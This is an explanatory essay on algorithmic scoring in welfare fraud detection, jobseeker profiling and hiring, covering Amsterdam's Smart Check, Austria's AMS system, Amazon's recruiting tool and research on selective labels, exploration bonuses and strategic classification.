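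Improving one measure can therefore make another worse. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, while still catching the same number of real problems, 27.9% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged would have been flagged wrongly. The gap between the two groups on this second measure would have grown from about 6 percentage points to nearly 12. No calculation can settle which gap matters more. An applicant who has done nothing wrong cares about the chance of being investigated, while an investigator wants flags to be equally reliable for both groups.

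The city ran this first version on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Officials also measured the bias of their caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than non-Dutch nationals and men.

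To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 cases involving non-Western nationals and in 40 of 100 involving Western nationals. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case, and each of the other 40 non-Western cases counts as one and a quarter, the group's problem rate falls to 50%. Swapping the two weights for the Western group raises its rate to 50%. The model is then less likely to use facts correlated with nationality to predict problems.

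On the test data, this almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, but the difference between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction could also leave hard-to-detect bias against combinations of groups, such as migrant women. Unlike the health care researchers, who replaced spending with a measure of illness, Amsterdam's team kept the same label. The weights therefore changed the influence of past investigators' judgements but did not make those judgements more accurate.

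### The pilot and the decision to stop

Between June and August 2023 the city used the corrected model on almost 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

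A plausible explanation for the increase in investigations is that more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half of all cases are problems, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 that a given case is one. If only 7 in 100 are problems, the same evidence means odds of 56 × 7 to 44 × 93, or a risk of about 9%. The city was probably investigating many people whose true risk was far lower than their score. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off.

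The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, since a pilot of this size contains few wrongly flagged people in each group. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain too, because published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot or the model replaced them completely.

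In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

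Some of the people who built Smart Check thought this was too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers even though its own test had found their decisions biased. This is a serious objection, because a biased model should be compared with the process it would replace, and nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. But the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model, which flagged more people for investigation with no clear gain in accuracy.

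The critics objected to the system's purpose as well as its results. Members of the Participation Council thought the city should pay more attention to the rising cost of living and to the number of changes claimants must report. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. If the goal is to pay everyone the right amount, failing to pay these people is also an error, but a label taken from fraud investigations cannot include it.

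### Harm from fixed rules

Benefit systems can do as much damage without learning anything from data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned $500 in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income and claimed benefits. The government demanded money back unless they could disprove this with old payslips. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS treated mismatches in unemployment claims as fraud, and the state falsely accused 40,000 people, according to the Pulitzer Center's article on Amsterdam. Better training data would not have helped, because the errors were in rules that officials had written. In the Dutch cities a high score led to an investigation,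 but in Australia and Michigan the calculation itself could produce a debt or an accusation, which the claimant then had to disprove.

### Welfare scoring in 2026

Other European governments have continued to score claimants. In France, the family benefits agency, CNAF, gives every recipient a monthly risk score and uses it to choose whom to check. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that 25 organisations are challenging the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The agency published the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026. The campaigners welcomed this but said that the agency had recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study, which they had obtained.

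According to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), CNAF replaced its 2018 model with a new version in January, and the internal study covered both. The campaigners had to ask separately for the old version, which was in use when the agency made the decision they are challenging. Even when code is published, outsiders can have trouble establishing which model scored a person on a given date.

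The EU's rules on high-risk AI systems do not cover Britain, which is testing its own model. In October 2026 an MP asked how many benefit claims AI had referred for investigation and how the results differed between groups. The government replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

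The two statements are compatible, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and need not involve suspicion of fraud. That distinction would help claimants if reviewers did not treat errors as fraud. A model trained on past reviews would still have the problem of selective labels.

Human involvement may also do little to make claimants accept AI in welfare decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on such use of AI. Offering them a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly, and they still rejected it. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design of these systems. Amsterdam did so, and the group it consulted asked the city to stop the project.

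## Austria's scoring of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a score that predicted an unemployed person's chance of finding work, to help decide who should get its most expensive help. The AMS planned to concentrate training and subsidised jobs on people with middling chances, because it assumed that people with good chances would find work anyway and that the programmes did too little for people with poor chances.

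*Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) traces this plan to 2015. Unemployment in Austria had risen sharply after the financial crisis, and long-term unemployment stayed high even when the economy recovered. The AMS had a limited budget and believed its programmes were achieving less for their cost. It commissioned the research company Synthesis Forschung to build a model, later called AMAS, from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system".

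### Two predictions and three groups

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) explains that the model predicted two outcomes for each person who registered as unemployed. The short-term outcome was at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term outcome was at least 180 days within two years. The AMS combined the two predictions to sort people into three groups.

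| Group | Condition | Support planned |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Mainly help with job search and training for a specific job |
| Middle | Everyone else | Nearly all programmes, and the most contact with counsellors |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Mainly a cheaper outside counselling service |

The AMS no longer wanted to offer the low group its more expensive programmes routinely. In 2020 a grant for course fees cost about €1,100 per person, training about €3,000 and a wage subsidy for an employer €4,450. A temporary job in a social enterprise or non-profit project cost between €7,800 and €9,200. In a text for its clients, the AMS said another reason for sending the low group to outside providers was to free its own staff's time for the middle group and for finding vacancies.

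Under the plan, people in official target groups would keep their access to programmes whatever their score. The AMS also never put anyone under 25 in the low group.

To calculate a chance, the system looked up past clients with the same combination of characteristics. If 25 out of 50 such people had found enough work, the chance was 50%. There were 81,000 possible combinations, but about 49,000 had never occurred and many others were rare, so Synthesis left out some characteristics until it had enough similar people.

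### What the weights recorded

Holl and colleagues published an equation for one of the system's 96 versions, which predicts the short-term outcome on the day a person registers. The equation starts from a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship and no more than compulsory schooling. He has no health impairment or care duties, lives in a district with a strong labour market and has a service occupation. He worked for at least three-quarters of the past four years and never registered as unemployed in that time. His score, s, is 0.10. Every difference from this man adds a weight to the score or subtracts one, and the formula

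chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

turns the result into a probability, which for him is 52%.

| Difference from the reference person | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
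| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |

The differences add up. A woman over 50 with care duties who otherwise matches the reference person has a chance of 29%.

Critics called these weights discriminatory. The AMS replied that they described the labour market as it is. If employers are reluctant to hire people over 50, removing age from the model will only make it overestimate older people's chances. The AMS also said a person's work history mattered most, and the weights support this. Somebody who had worked for less than three-quarters of the past four years lost 0.74. Somebody who had registered as unemployed in at least three of those years gained 1.98, which would raise the reference person's chance to 89%. This probably reflects seasonal workers, who lose their jobs every winter and get them back in spring. The prediction is sensible, but it counts these workers as successes even though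 they will be out of work again within the year.

The model counted care duties only for women, so it could not show whether looking after children or relatives also reduces a man's chances. The figure of 81,000 combinations is correct only if men have no care category.

Even if the model described jobseekers' chances with perfect accuracy, the AMS would still have to decide how to use that description. Suppose a man and a woman both match the reference person, except that each had one short spell of unemployment in the past four years. This adds 0.65 to both scores. His chance is 68%, which puts him in the high group, and hers is 65%, which puts her in the middle group, where she would have access to more help than he would. At the boundary between the middle and low groups, a negative weight for women would instead make some of them lose access to the expensive programmes. The published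 equation doesn't cover that boundary, which depends on the long-term prediction.

The weights also don't necessarily reflect causes. A person who had taken a training course in the past four years lost 0.21, and one who had held a subsidised job lost 0.43. This is more likely because counsellors had tended to offer these AMS programmes to people who were already struggling than because the programmes harmed people's prospects.

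### Three people and one training place

Suppose the AMS has one place on a training course and three candidates.

| | Chance of work without the course | Chance with the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Bruno | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Clara | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

If the office helps the person with the lowest chance, Clara gets the place and her chance rises by 5 points. If it chooses by gain from the course (the treatment effect), Bruno gets the place and his chance rises by 20 points. Over 100 such courses, the first rule would put about 5 more people in work and the second about 20. With two places, the rules would agree, since both would leave out Anna. But an office that judged the course by how many participants later had jobs would prefer Anna, who gains almost nothing from it.

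A model that predicts only the chance of finding work can at best produce the first column. Those figures, 80, 40 and 20, don't show that Bruno would gain four times as much as Clara. In practice even that column is uncertain, because past clients' results mix chances with and without help, as the pneumonia records did.

An office may still have good reason to choose Clara if it thinks it owes most to those with the worst prospects, even if it achieves less overall. To prefer her, it would have to value a one-point gain in her chances more than four times as highly as the same gain in Bruno's. That is a moral judgement about need, and a prediction can inform it. The AMS made a different argument, about getting more results for the money.

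Holl and colleagues measured how often the model correctly predicted whether somebody would find enough work, treating any chance of 50% or less as a prediction of failure. The model therefore predicts failure for everyone in the low group, and anyone there who finds work thanks to a course counts as an error. Successful help makes the predictions look worse, as it did with the American pupils at risk of dropping out, so this test would not have shown whether the AMS was choosing the right people.

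### When the middle group should come first

If the office applied the AMS's cut-offs to the first column, Bruno would be in the middle group, and he is the right choice. The AMS's plan works whenever gains follow this pattern. People like Anna, who have an 80% chance, can gain at most 20 points, while people like Clara could in principle gain 80. Concentrating on the middle group therefore makes sense only if the low group faces obstacles that the programmes cannot remove, or if something cheaper would help its members about as much.

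The best evidence of who benefits from a programme would come from a lottery for scarce places within each group. The AMS could then compare winners with losers several years later, separately for each programme. A second lottery could compare the expensive programmes with the outside counselling planned for the low group. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the responsible ministry (BMASGK) promised that a research institute would observe the system's introduction and report on problems. Observing how offices use a score is useful, but it does not show who benefits from a course.

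Eppel and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research came closest to such a test. They reconstructed the AMS's model and used it to work out which group each unemployed person in 2014–2017 would have belonged to. The AMS was not yet using the groups, so people in the low group still got the expensive programmes. The researchers matched participants with similar unemployed people who had received no such help and compared the two for up to five years.

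The AMS may have misjudged the low group, because temporary jobs in social enterprises and non-profit projects helped that group more than the middle group. Three years after starting, 24.0% of participants from the low group had unsubsidised work, and 18.4% would have had it anyway, a gain of 5.6 percentage points. In the middle group, 43.1% had unsubsidised work and 38.7% would have had it anyway, a gain of 4.4 points. Choosing participants by the employment rate alone would therefore favour the group that gained less.

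Wage subsidies raised employment after three years by an estimated 18.3 percentage points in the middle group and 23.9 in the low group. Both estimates are too high because they rest on the assumption that no employer would have hired the person without the subsidy. Eppel and colleagues expect unnecessary subsidies to be more common in the middle group, so correcting for them would probably widen the gap between the groups.

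The results for the other programmes depend more on how long one waits. The table shows the extra days of unsubsidised work per participant.

| Programme | Middle group, 3 years | Low group, 3 years | Middle group, 5 years | Low group, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training through outside providers | 3 | 4 | 40 | 22 |
| Grants for course fees | 40 | 45 | 64 | 64 |
| Temporary jobs in projects | −7 | 29 | 27 | 62 |

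The early figures are low partly because people on a course or in a project have less time to look for ordinary work. Over five years, training is the only programme in the table that helped the middle group more than the low group, so it is the best support for the AMS's plan. But the low group would have had little work without training, and its proportional gain was slightly larger.

Eppel and colleagues conclude that moving these programmes to the middle group would probably not have made them more effective. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the Austrian Trade Union Federation, which represent employees, commissioned the study and had reason to welcome this result. A more serious weakness is that matching adjusts only for recorded differences. If counsellors gave places to the most motivated people in the low group, the study overstates how well the programmes worked for that group. But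 the same could have happened in the middle group, and the bias would have to be much stronger in the low group to reverse the result for temporary jobs or wage subsidies.

The study did not evaluate the outside counselling service, which might have produced similar gains at a lower cost, as the AMS hoped. Too few people in the high group had used the expensive programmes to estimate their effects reliably, so the AMS may well have been right about that group. Effects also varied considerably within each group, and the researchers suggest that education and health may predict who benefits better than the estimated chance of finding work does.

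### The ban and the court case

The AMS tested the system from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis. The authority argued that the law gave the AMS general tasks but did not clearly permit profiling, which creates new information about a person. It also thought the system might break the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, whose Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Counsellors formally made the final decision, but the authority feared that some would simply adopt the score.

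In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban because counsellors would make the final decision. The authority appealed to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which waited for the EU's Court of Justice to decide a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if somebody else, such as a bank, relies heavily on it. Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the 2020 ruling, although it rejected several of the authority's objections to the legal basis.

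The case returned to the Federal Administrative Court, which again ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025. According to the trade publication PPC Land, several safeguards persuaded the judges. Counsellors had to interview each person before assessing their chances. They could correct the score, and the system could not overwrite the correction. Managers could see how often counsellors made changes and step in if a counsellor accepted every score. The court found that people in the low group could still use 90–95% of support measures. In that figure, however, a cheap workshop counts as much as a year of skilled training, and the AMS excluded the low group from expensive specialist courses.

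In slides for staff training, the AMS (2020) called the score a "second opinion" and left decisions to counsellors, except for some jobseekers, such as young people, whom a fixed rule assigned to a group. Researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) had found that the score would have far-reaching consequences for jobseekers and staff even if it was meant only as an extra aid. They recommended giving jobseekers the right to see the data and to object. Because the AMS never made the system compulsory, nobody could observe how often counsellors under time pressure would have overruled it.

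The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Eurofound writes that the ruling supports continued use of the system. However, in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, says that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. He does not intend to revive the system, and expects that anyone building such a tool today would use AI instead of the older statistics.

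The litigation was about whether the AMS had legal authority to calculate the score and who would make the decision, not whether the chance of finding work was the right thing to predict. The safeguards do not help much with that question. The model ignored motivation, debts, addiction and housing problems, so a counsellor who learned of them in an interview could correct a person's predicted chance of finding work. This would improve the estimate, but the counsellor would still have to guess how much a course would help.

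### Better predictions or more places

The focus on a middle group was unusual. Eppel and colleagues report that employment services in other countries mostly use profiling to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment, like Clara in the example, and help them early. Experience abroad suggests that profiling can save money, partly by reducing spending on people who would have found work anyway. That supports the AMS's plan for the high group more than its plan for the low one.

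An office that wants to help those at greatest risk can improve its predictions or expand its programme to take more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare these options using German administrative records of 553,980 spells of unemployment among 274,515 people. They trained a model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days a person would remain unemployed, up to two years. They tested it on spells that began in 2015, when the outcomes of all the training cases were already known, as they would be in real use.

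The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed (an R² of 0.15), which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of the unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An office that examined the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of the long-term cases, and one that examined 25% would find 56%. An earlier German profiling study had found almost the same shares, 29% and 58%. To find three-quarters of the long-term cases, the office would need to examine about 40% of all jobseekers.

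The researchers compare the two options by dividing the gain from more places by the gain from better prediction. A ratio of 2 means that adding places identifies twice as many additional people at risk as raising R² by the same amount. They also derive a formula for a simplified case in which outcomes and errors follow a bell curve. The table applies it to an office looking for the worst-off 15% with room to examine 15%.

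| Starting R² | Share of the worst-off found | With room for another 10% of jobseekers | With R² higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 25% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 32% | 47% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 96% | 100% |

An office that has been choosing at random gains more from its first rough model than from extra places. At the German model's R² of 0.15, adding places lets the office find about 2.3 times as many additional people as improving its predictions. The office should therefore pay for places unless they cost more than 2.3 times as much as the improved model. Improving predictions helps more again only when they are already close to perfect, which employment services are unlikely to achieve. The case for more places is stronger when an office can examine fewer people. The German records broadly followed this pattern, although their outcomes do not fit a bell curve.

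The costs matter as much as the ratio. A better model may be a one-time expense, while more places mean more salaries every year. If an improvement in prediction costs a quarter as much as the same increase in places, it is the better choice over a wider range of conditions. Extra places are still very effective when an office can examine only a few people.

The comparison also assumes that examining someone who is not at risk does no harm. That is reasonable for an extra interview with a counsellor, but not for a fraud investigation. More importantly for the AMS, the study measures how many of the worst-off an office finds, not how much it helps them. An office could find every Clara and offer each a course worth 5 points. It would need evidence like Eppel and colleagues' to know whether another programme would help more.

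The researchers also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree that sorts people using at most four questions about each person. Its R² was only about 5% lower than the complex model's, and it found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk, depending on how many the office could examine. The office could make up for the lost accuracy by examining a few more people. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, so a counsellor could explain it to a jobseeker.

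## Ranking job applicants

Many employers now sort job applications with software. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a study that found an average of 250 applications for each corporate job posting, and a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany, 94% of whom used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. The most common tools keep track of applications and let recruiters screen out CVs that lack a stated requirement. More advanced tools learn from records of earlier applicants to predict who will suit the job.

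### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known attempt to rank job applicants with machine learning was Amazon's. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built programs that rated candidates from one to five stars. One source said the company wanted to put in 100 CVs, get back the best five and hire those people.

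The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and they marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed, and more to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

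Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms as neutral. The sources said the models could still sort candidates in other ways that discriminated against women.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 500 men and 500 women of equal ability once applied to a company, which hired 100 of the men and 50 of the women. Engineers then remove every direct sign of gender from the records. The word "executed" appears on 60% of the men's CVs and 20% of the women's. The word is unrelated to ability, and within each sex, the company hired applicants with and without it at the same rate.

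| | Men | Women | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV contains "executed" | 300 | 100 | 70 | 17.5% |
| CV does not contain it | 200 | 400 | 80 | 13.3% |

A model trained on these records gives a higher score to anyone who uses the word. Men's scores average 15.8% and women's 14.2%, so one harmless verb restores about a sixth of the original gap of 10 percentage points. With 50,000 terms, a model can combine many such words.

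Some retellings claim more than the evidence supports. Li and colleagues write that Amazon was widely criticised for "using" the algorithm, and Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says Amazon abandoned the tool because the company could not rule out further discrimination. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon told him its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. His article does not identify any woman who lost a job because of the tool.

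Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources described its results as almost random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon kept a much weaker version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

The usual explanation for the bias, that most of the CVs came from men, is incomplete. If a company received 900 CVs from men and 100 from women and hired a tenth of each group, penalising the word "women's" would not help a model predict who was hired. Amazon may also have hired a smaller share of the women who applied, or the models may have rated CVs by how closely they resembled earlier ones, so that a CV could lose points just for containing a rare word. Dastin does not say which outcome the models learned to predict. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring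 Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, assumes they rated CVs by resemblance. She argues that a tool that does this is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

### What an employer never learns about the people it rejects

An employer learns how good an applicant is only after an interview or, better, some months of work. Its records therefore have selective labels, as the fraud investigators' did, and in hiring most of the labels are missing. Li and colleagues studied a large American company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. The company interviewed about 54 of every 1,000 applicants and hired about six, so nobody knows how the other 946 would have done in an interview.

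Developers deal with this gap in different ways, and their choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a company received applications from 100 graduates of each of two colleges. It interviewed 20 Northgate graduates and hired four, and it interviewed two Southgate graduates and hired one.

| What the model learns to predict | Northgate | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether recruiters offered an interview | 20% | 2% |
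| Whether the company hired the person, counting everyone without an interview as a failure | 4% | 1% |
| Whether the company hired the person, using only those it interviewed | 20% | 50% |

Li and colleagues describe the top two choices as common in the industry. Both treat a recruiter's decision as a fact about the applicant, so if a recruiter never interviews Southgate graduates, the data will show them as poor candidates. The last choice avoids this, but here it relies on two interviews, which are too few to tell whether Southgate's true rate is 50% or 10%. The employer can find out only by interviewing more Southgate graduates, but a model that always picks the highest prediction will select them only if their predictions are already high.

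### A bonus for uncertainty

Statisticians compare this situation to a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try one that might pay better. Over many plays, it is usually a mistake to stick with the best machine so far, because the gambler may never find a better one.

Li and colleagues built two models that treat this choice differently. Both estimate the probability that the company would hire an applicant after an interview. The ordinary model ranks people by this estimate alone. The exploring model uses

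score = Ê[Y | X; D] + α × B(X; D),

where Y is 1 if an interview would lead to the applicant being hired and 0 if not, X is the applicant's record and D is the data from earlier interviews. The term with the hat, Ê, is the ordinary prediction. B is a bonus for being unlike the people already in the data, and α, which the researchers set at 1.96, determines how much the bonus counts. The bonus is

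B = √[(X − X̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (X − X̄)], with V = Σ (Xⱼ − X̄)(Xⱼ − X̄)ᵀ,

where X̄ is the average record and the sum runs over everyone in the data. An applicant gets a large bonus for differing from the average in a respect in which earlier interviewees varied little.

With a single characteristic, the formula divides the applicant's distance from the average by the square root of the sum of all the squared distances. Suppose the company has interviewed 2,500 people, 25 of whom had a theatre degree. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a theatre graduate a bonus of 0.39 and everybody else a bonus of 0.004. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 8% would rank above another applicant with 12%. Once the company has interviewed 75 more theatre graduates, the bonus falls to 0.19. If these graduates do badly, the prediction falls too, and the model stops choosing theatre graduates. The real model used many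 characteristics at once, and the bonuses differed much less between groups. Black and Hispanic applicants had only slightly larger bonuses on average.

The researchers trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then applied them to later applications. Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had chosen, and the researchers updated it after every 100 applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share the company would hire |
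|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary model chose far fewer of them than the recruiters did, and the exploring model chose far more, although it had no diversity target. Both models apparently chose much stronger candidates than the recruiters did. Li and colleagues conclude that the company did not have to trade quality for diversity, because its recruiters had been passing over stronger candidates for weaker ones from the same groups.

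### How far to trust the estimates

The 10% figure for recruiters is a direct count, but the models' figures are estimates because many of the applicants they chose were never interviewed. The researchers based these estimates on the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. Suppose a model picks 20 statisticians and 10 lawyers. If the company interviewed four similar statisticians and hired two, and interviewed ten similar lawyers and hired one, the estimate is 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 11 hires out of 30, or 37%.

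This fails if recruiters notice something that is missing from the data and pick the four best statisticians. Recruiters at this company had little chance to do so. They never met the applicants, and the software turned each application into standard fields, so they generally did not see cover letters or even the layout of a CV. The researchers could also test for this, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters could spot talent, the few applicants they let through should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

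Random assignment also allows a more cautious comparison among borderline applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired 8.5% of the borderline applicants with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. For the ordinary model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences favour the models, but they are small enough to be due to chance. The strongest evidence that the models beat the recruiters is therefore also the evidence that depends most on the similarity assumption.

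The label records whether the company hired someone, so biased interviewers would bias it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results show whether the models improve decisions by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings or promotion records for only about 200 of the people hired. In this group, the applicants whom recruiters were most likely to pick got top ratings less often, while the models' scores had either a positive relation to later success or no detectable one.

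They also tested two familiar remedies for bias. One was to remove race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model. The Black and Hispanic share of those chosen fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' level, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so the model with data on race treated being Asian as common. Without that data, it rated Asian applicants as more unusual because of their less common degrees and jobs, and gave them larger bonuses.

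The other remedy was a quota, which made the ordinary model choose each group in proportion to its share of applicants. This cut the model's estimated hiring rate from 32% to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The researchers attribute the drop to applying the quota to every 100 applications as they arrive, which forces the model to take about one Black or Hispanic candidate from each batch, whether that batch contains several excellent ones or none.

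In a simulation where Black applicants gradually became stronger, the exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the ordinary model, which rarely chose them and so had little data to learn from. In simulations where a minority group became weaker, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it chose from that group. It therefore gives people from unfamiliar groups a chance to prove themselves but does not guarantee them a share of interviews.

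The company never used either model. When the exploring model selected people for interview whom the recruiters had rejected, it could not learn how they would have done. Over the 16 months of real data, the researchers saw no sign that either model was learning. The extra diversity in the table therefore came from the bonus and might shrink as the bonus does. The gain in quality could also shrink if many employers adopted the method and competed for the same overlooked people.

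### When managers overrule the score

In Austria, a court accepted the jobseeker score partly because counsellors could correct it. Evidence from hiring suggests that such corrections do not always help. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Workers received several weeks of paid training, but half left within 99 days.

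The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning. An outside company had picked the questions by checking which answers were associated with later success in the job. About 48% of applicants scored green (the best result), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers could see the colour but did not have to follow it. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began.

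Firms adopted the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. People hired with the test stayed longer, by about 15% according to an earlier draft of *Discretion in Hiring*. The researchers also counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. The managers who made the most exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. If these managers had made exceptions only with good reason, perhaps after an impressive interview, they should have ended up with better workers than managers who followed the test mechanically. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error.

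Some of the apparent exceptions may not have been exceptions. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look as if they had ignored the test. The firms also did not choose at random which managers could use their own judgement. The finding concerns managers' averages, so an individual exception may well have been right.

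Length of employment is itself a proxy, and it favours the test, which its maker advertised as a way to reduce turnover. For about a quarter of the workers, the researchers also knew how much they produced per hour. Managers who made exceptions did not get more productive workers. But workers rated green, yellow and red produced about the same amount per hour, so the test seems to have identified who would stay rather than who would work faster, which is still valuable to firms that lose most of their staff within months.

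The service firms' results would not have justified following Amazon's tool. The firms' test was based on how people performed in a simple job held by thousands, and it predicted something the firms cared about. Sources described the Amazon tool's recommendations as close to random. Managers' freedom to overrule a score should depend on how good the score is and on what they know that it leaves out.

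### Applicants adapt

Slee (2019) argues in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* that people who care how an algorithm sorts them, such as job applicants, will change what they show it, and that making the algorithm more accurate cannot solve this problem. How hard they try depends on how difficult or expensive a change is, whether it affects the result and how much the result matters to them. A trial run may not reveal the problem, because applicants have little reason to adapt until many employers use the system.

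Computer scientists call the problem strategic classification. In an invented example, an employer interviews everyone whose CV scores at least 60 out of 100, and an unedited CV's score equals the applicant's true suitability. Polishing a CV raises its score without making the applicant more suitable. Each extra point costs €20 and an interview is worth €300 to each applicant, so applicants will pay for up to 15 extra points if that gets them an interview.

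| Situation | Cut-off | True suitability needed for an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody polishes | 60 | 60 |
| Polishing costs €20 a point | 60 | 45 |
| The employer raises the cut-off | 75 | 60 |
| Some applicants pay only €10 a point | 75 | 45 for them, 60 for the others |
| Polishing is free | Any | None |

When the employer raises the cut-off to 75, it gets back exactly the people it originally wanted. But those with a suitability between 60 and 74 now have to polish their applications, which benefits nobody, and a person with 70 who is too honest or too badly informed to polish doesn't get an interview. If some applicants can polish more easily, because they have a career coach or a friend in the industry, the employer will reject some suitable people or interview some unsuitable ones wherever it sets the cut-off. Which mistakes it makes will depend on who can get help.

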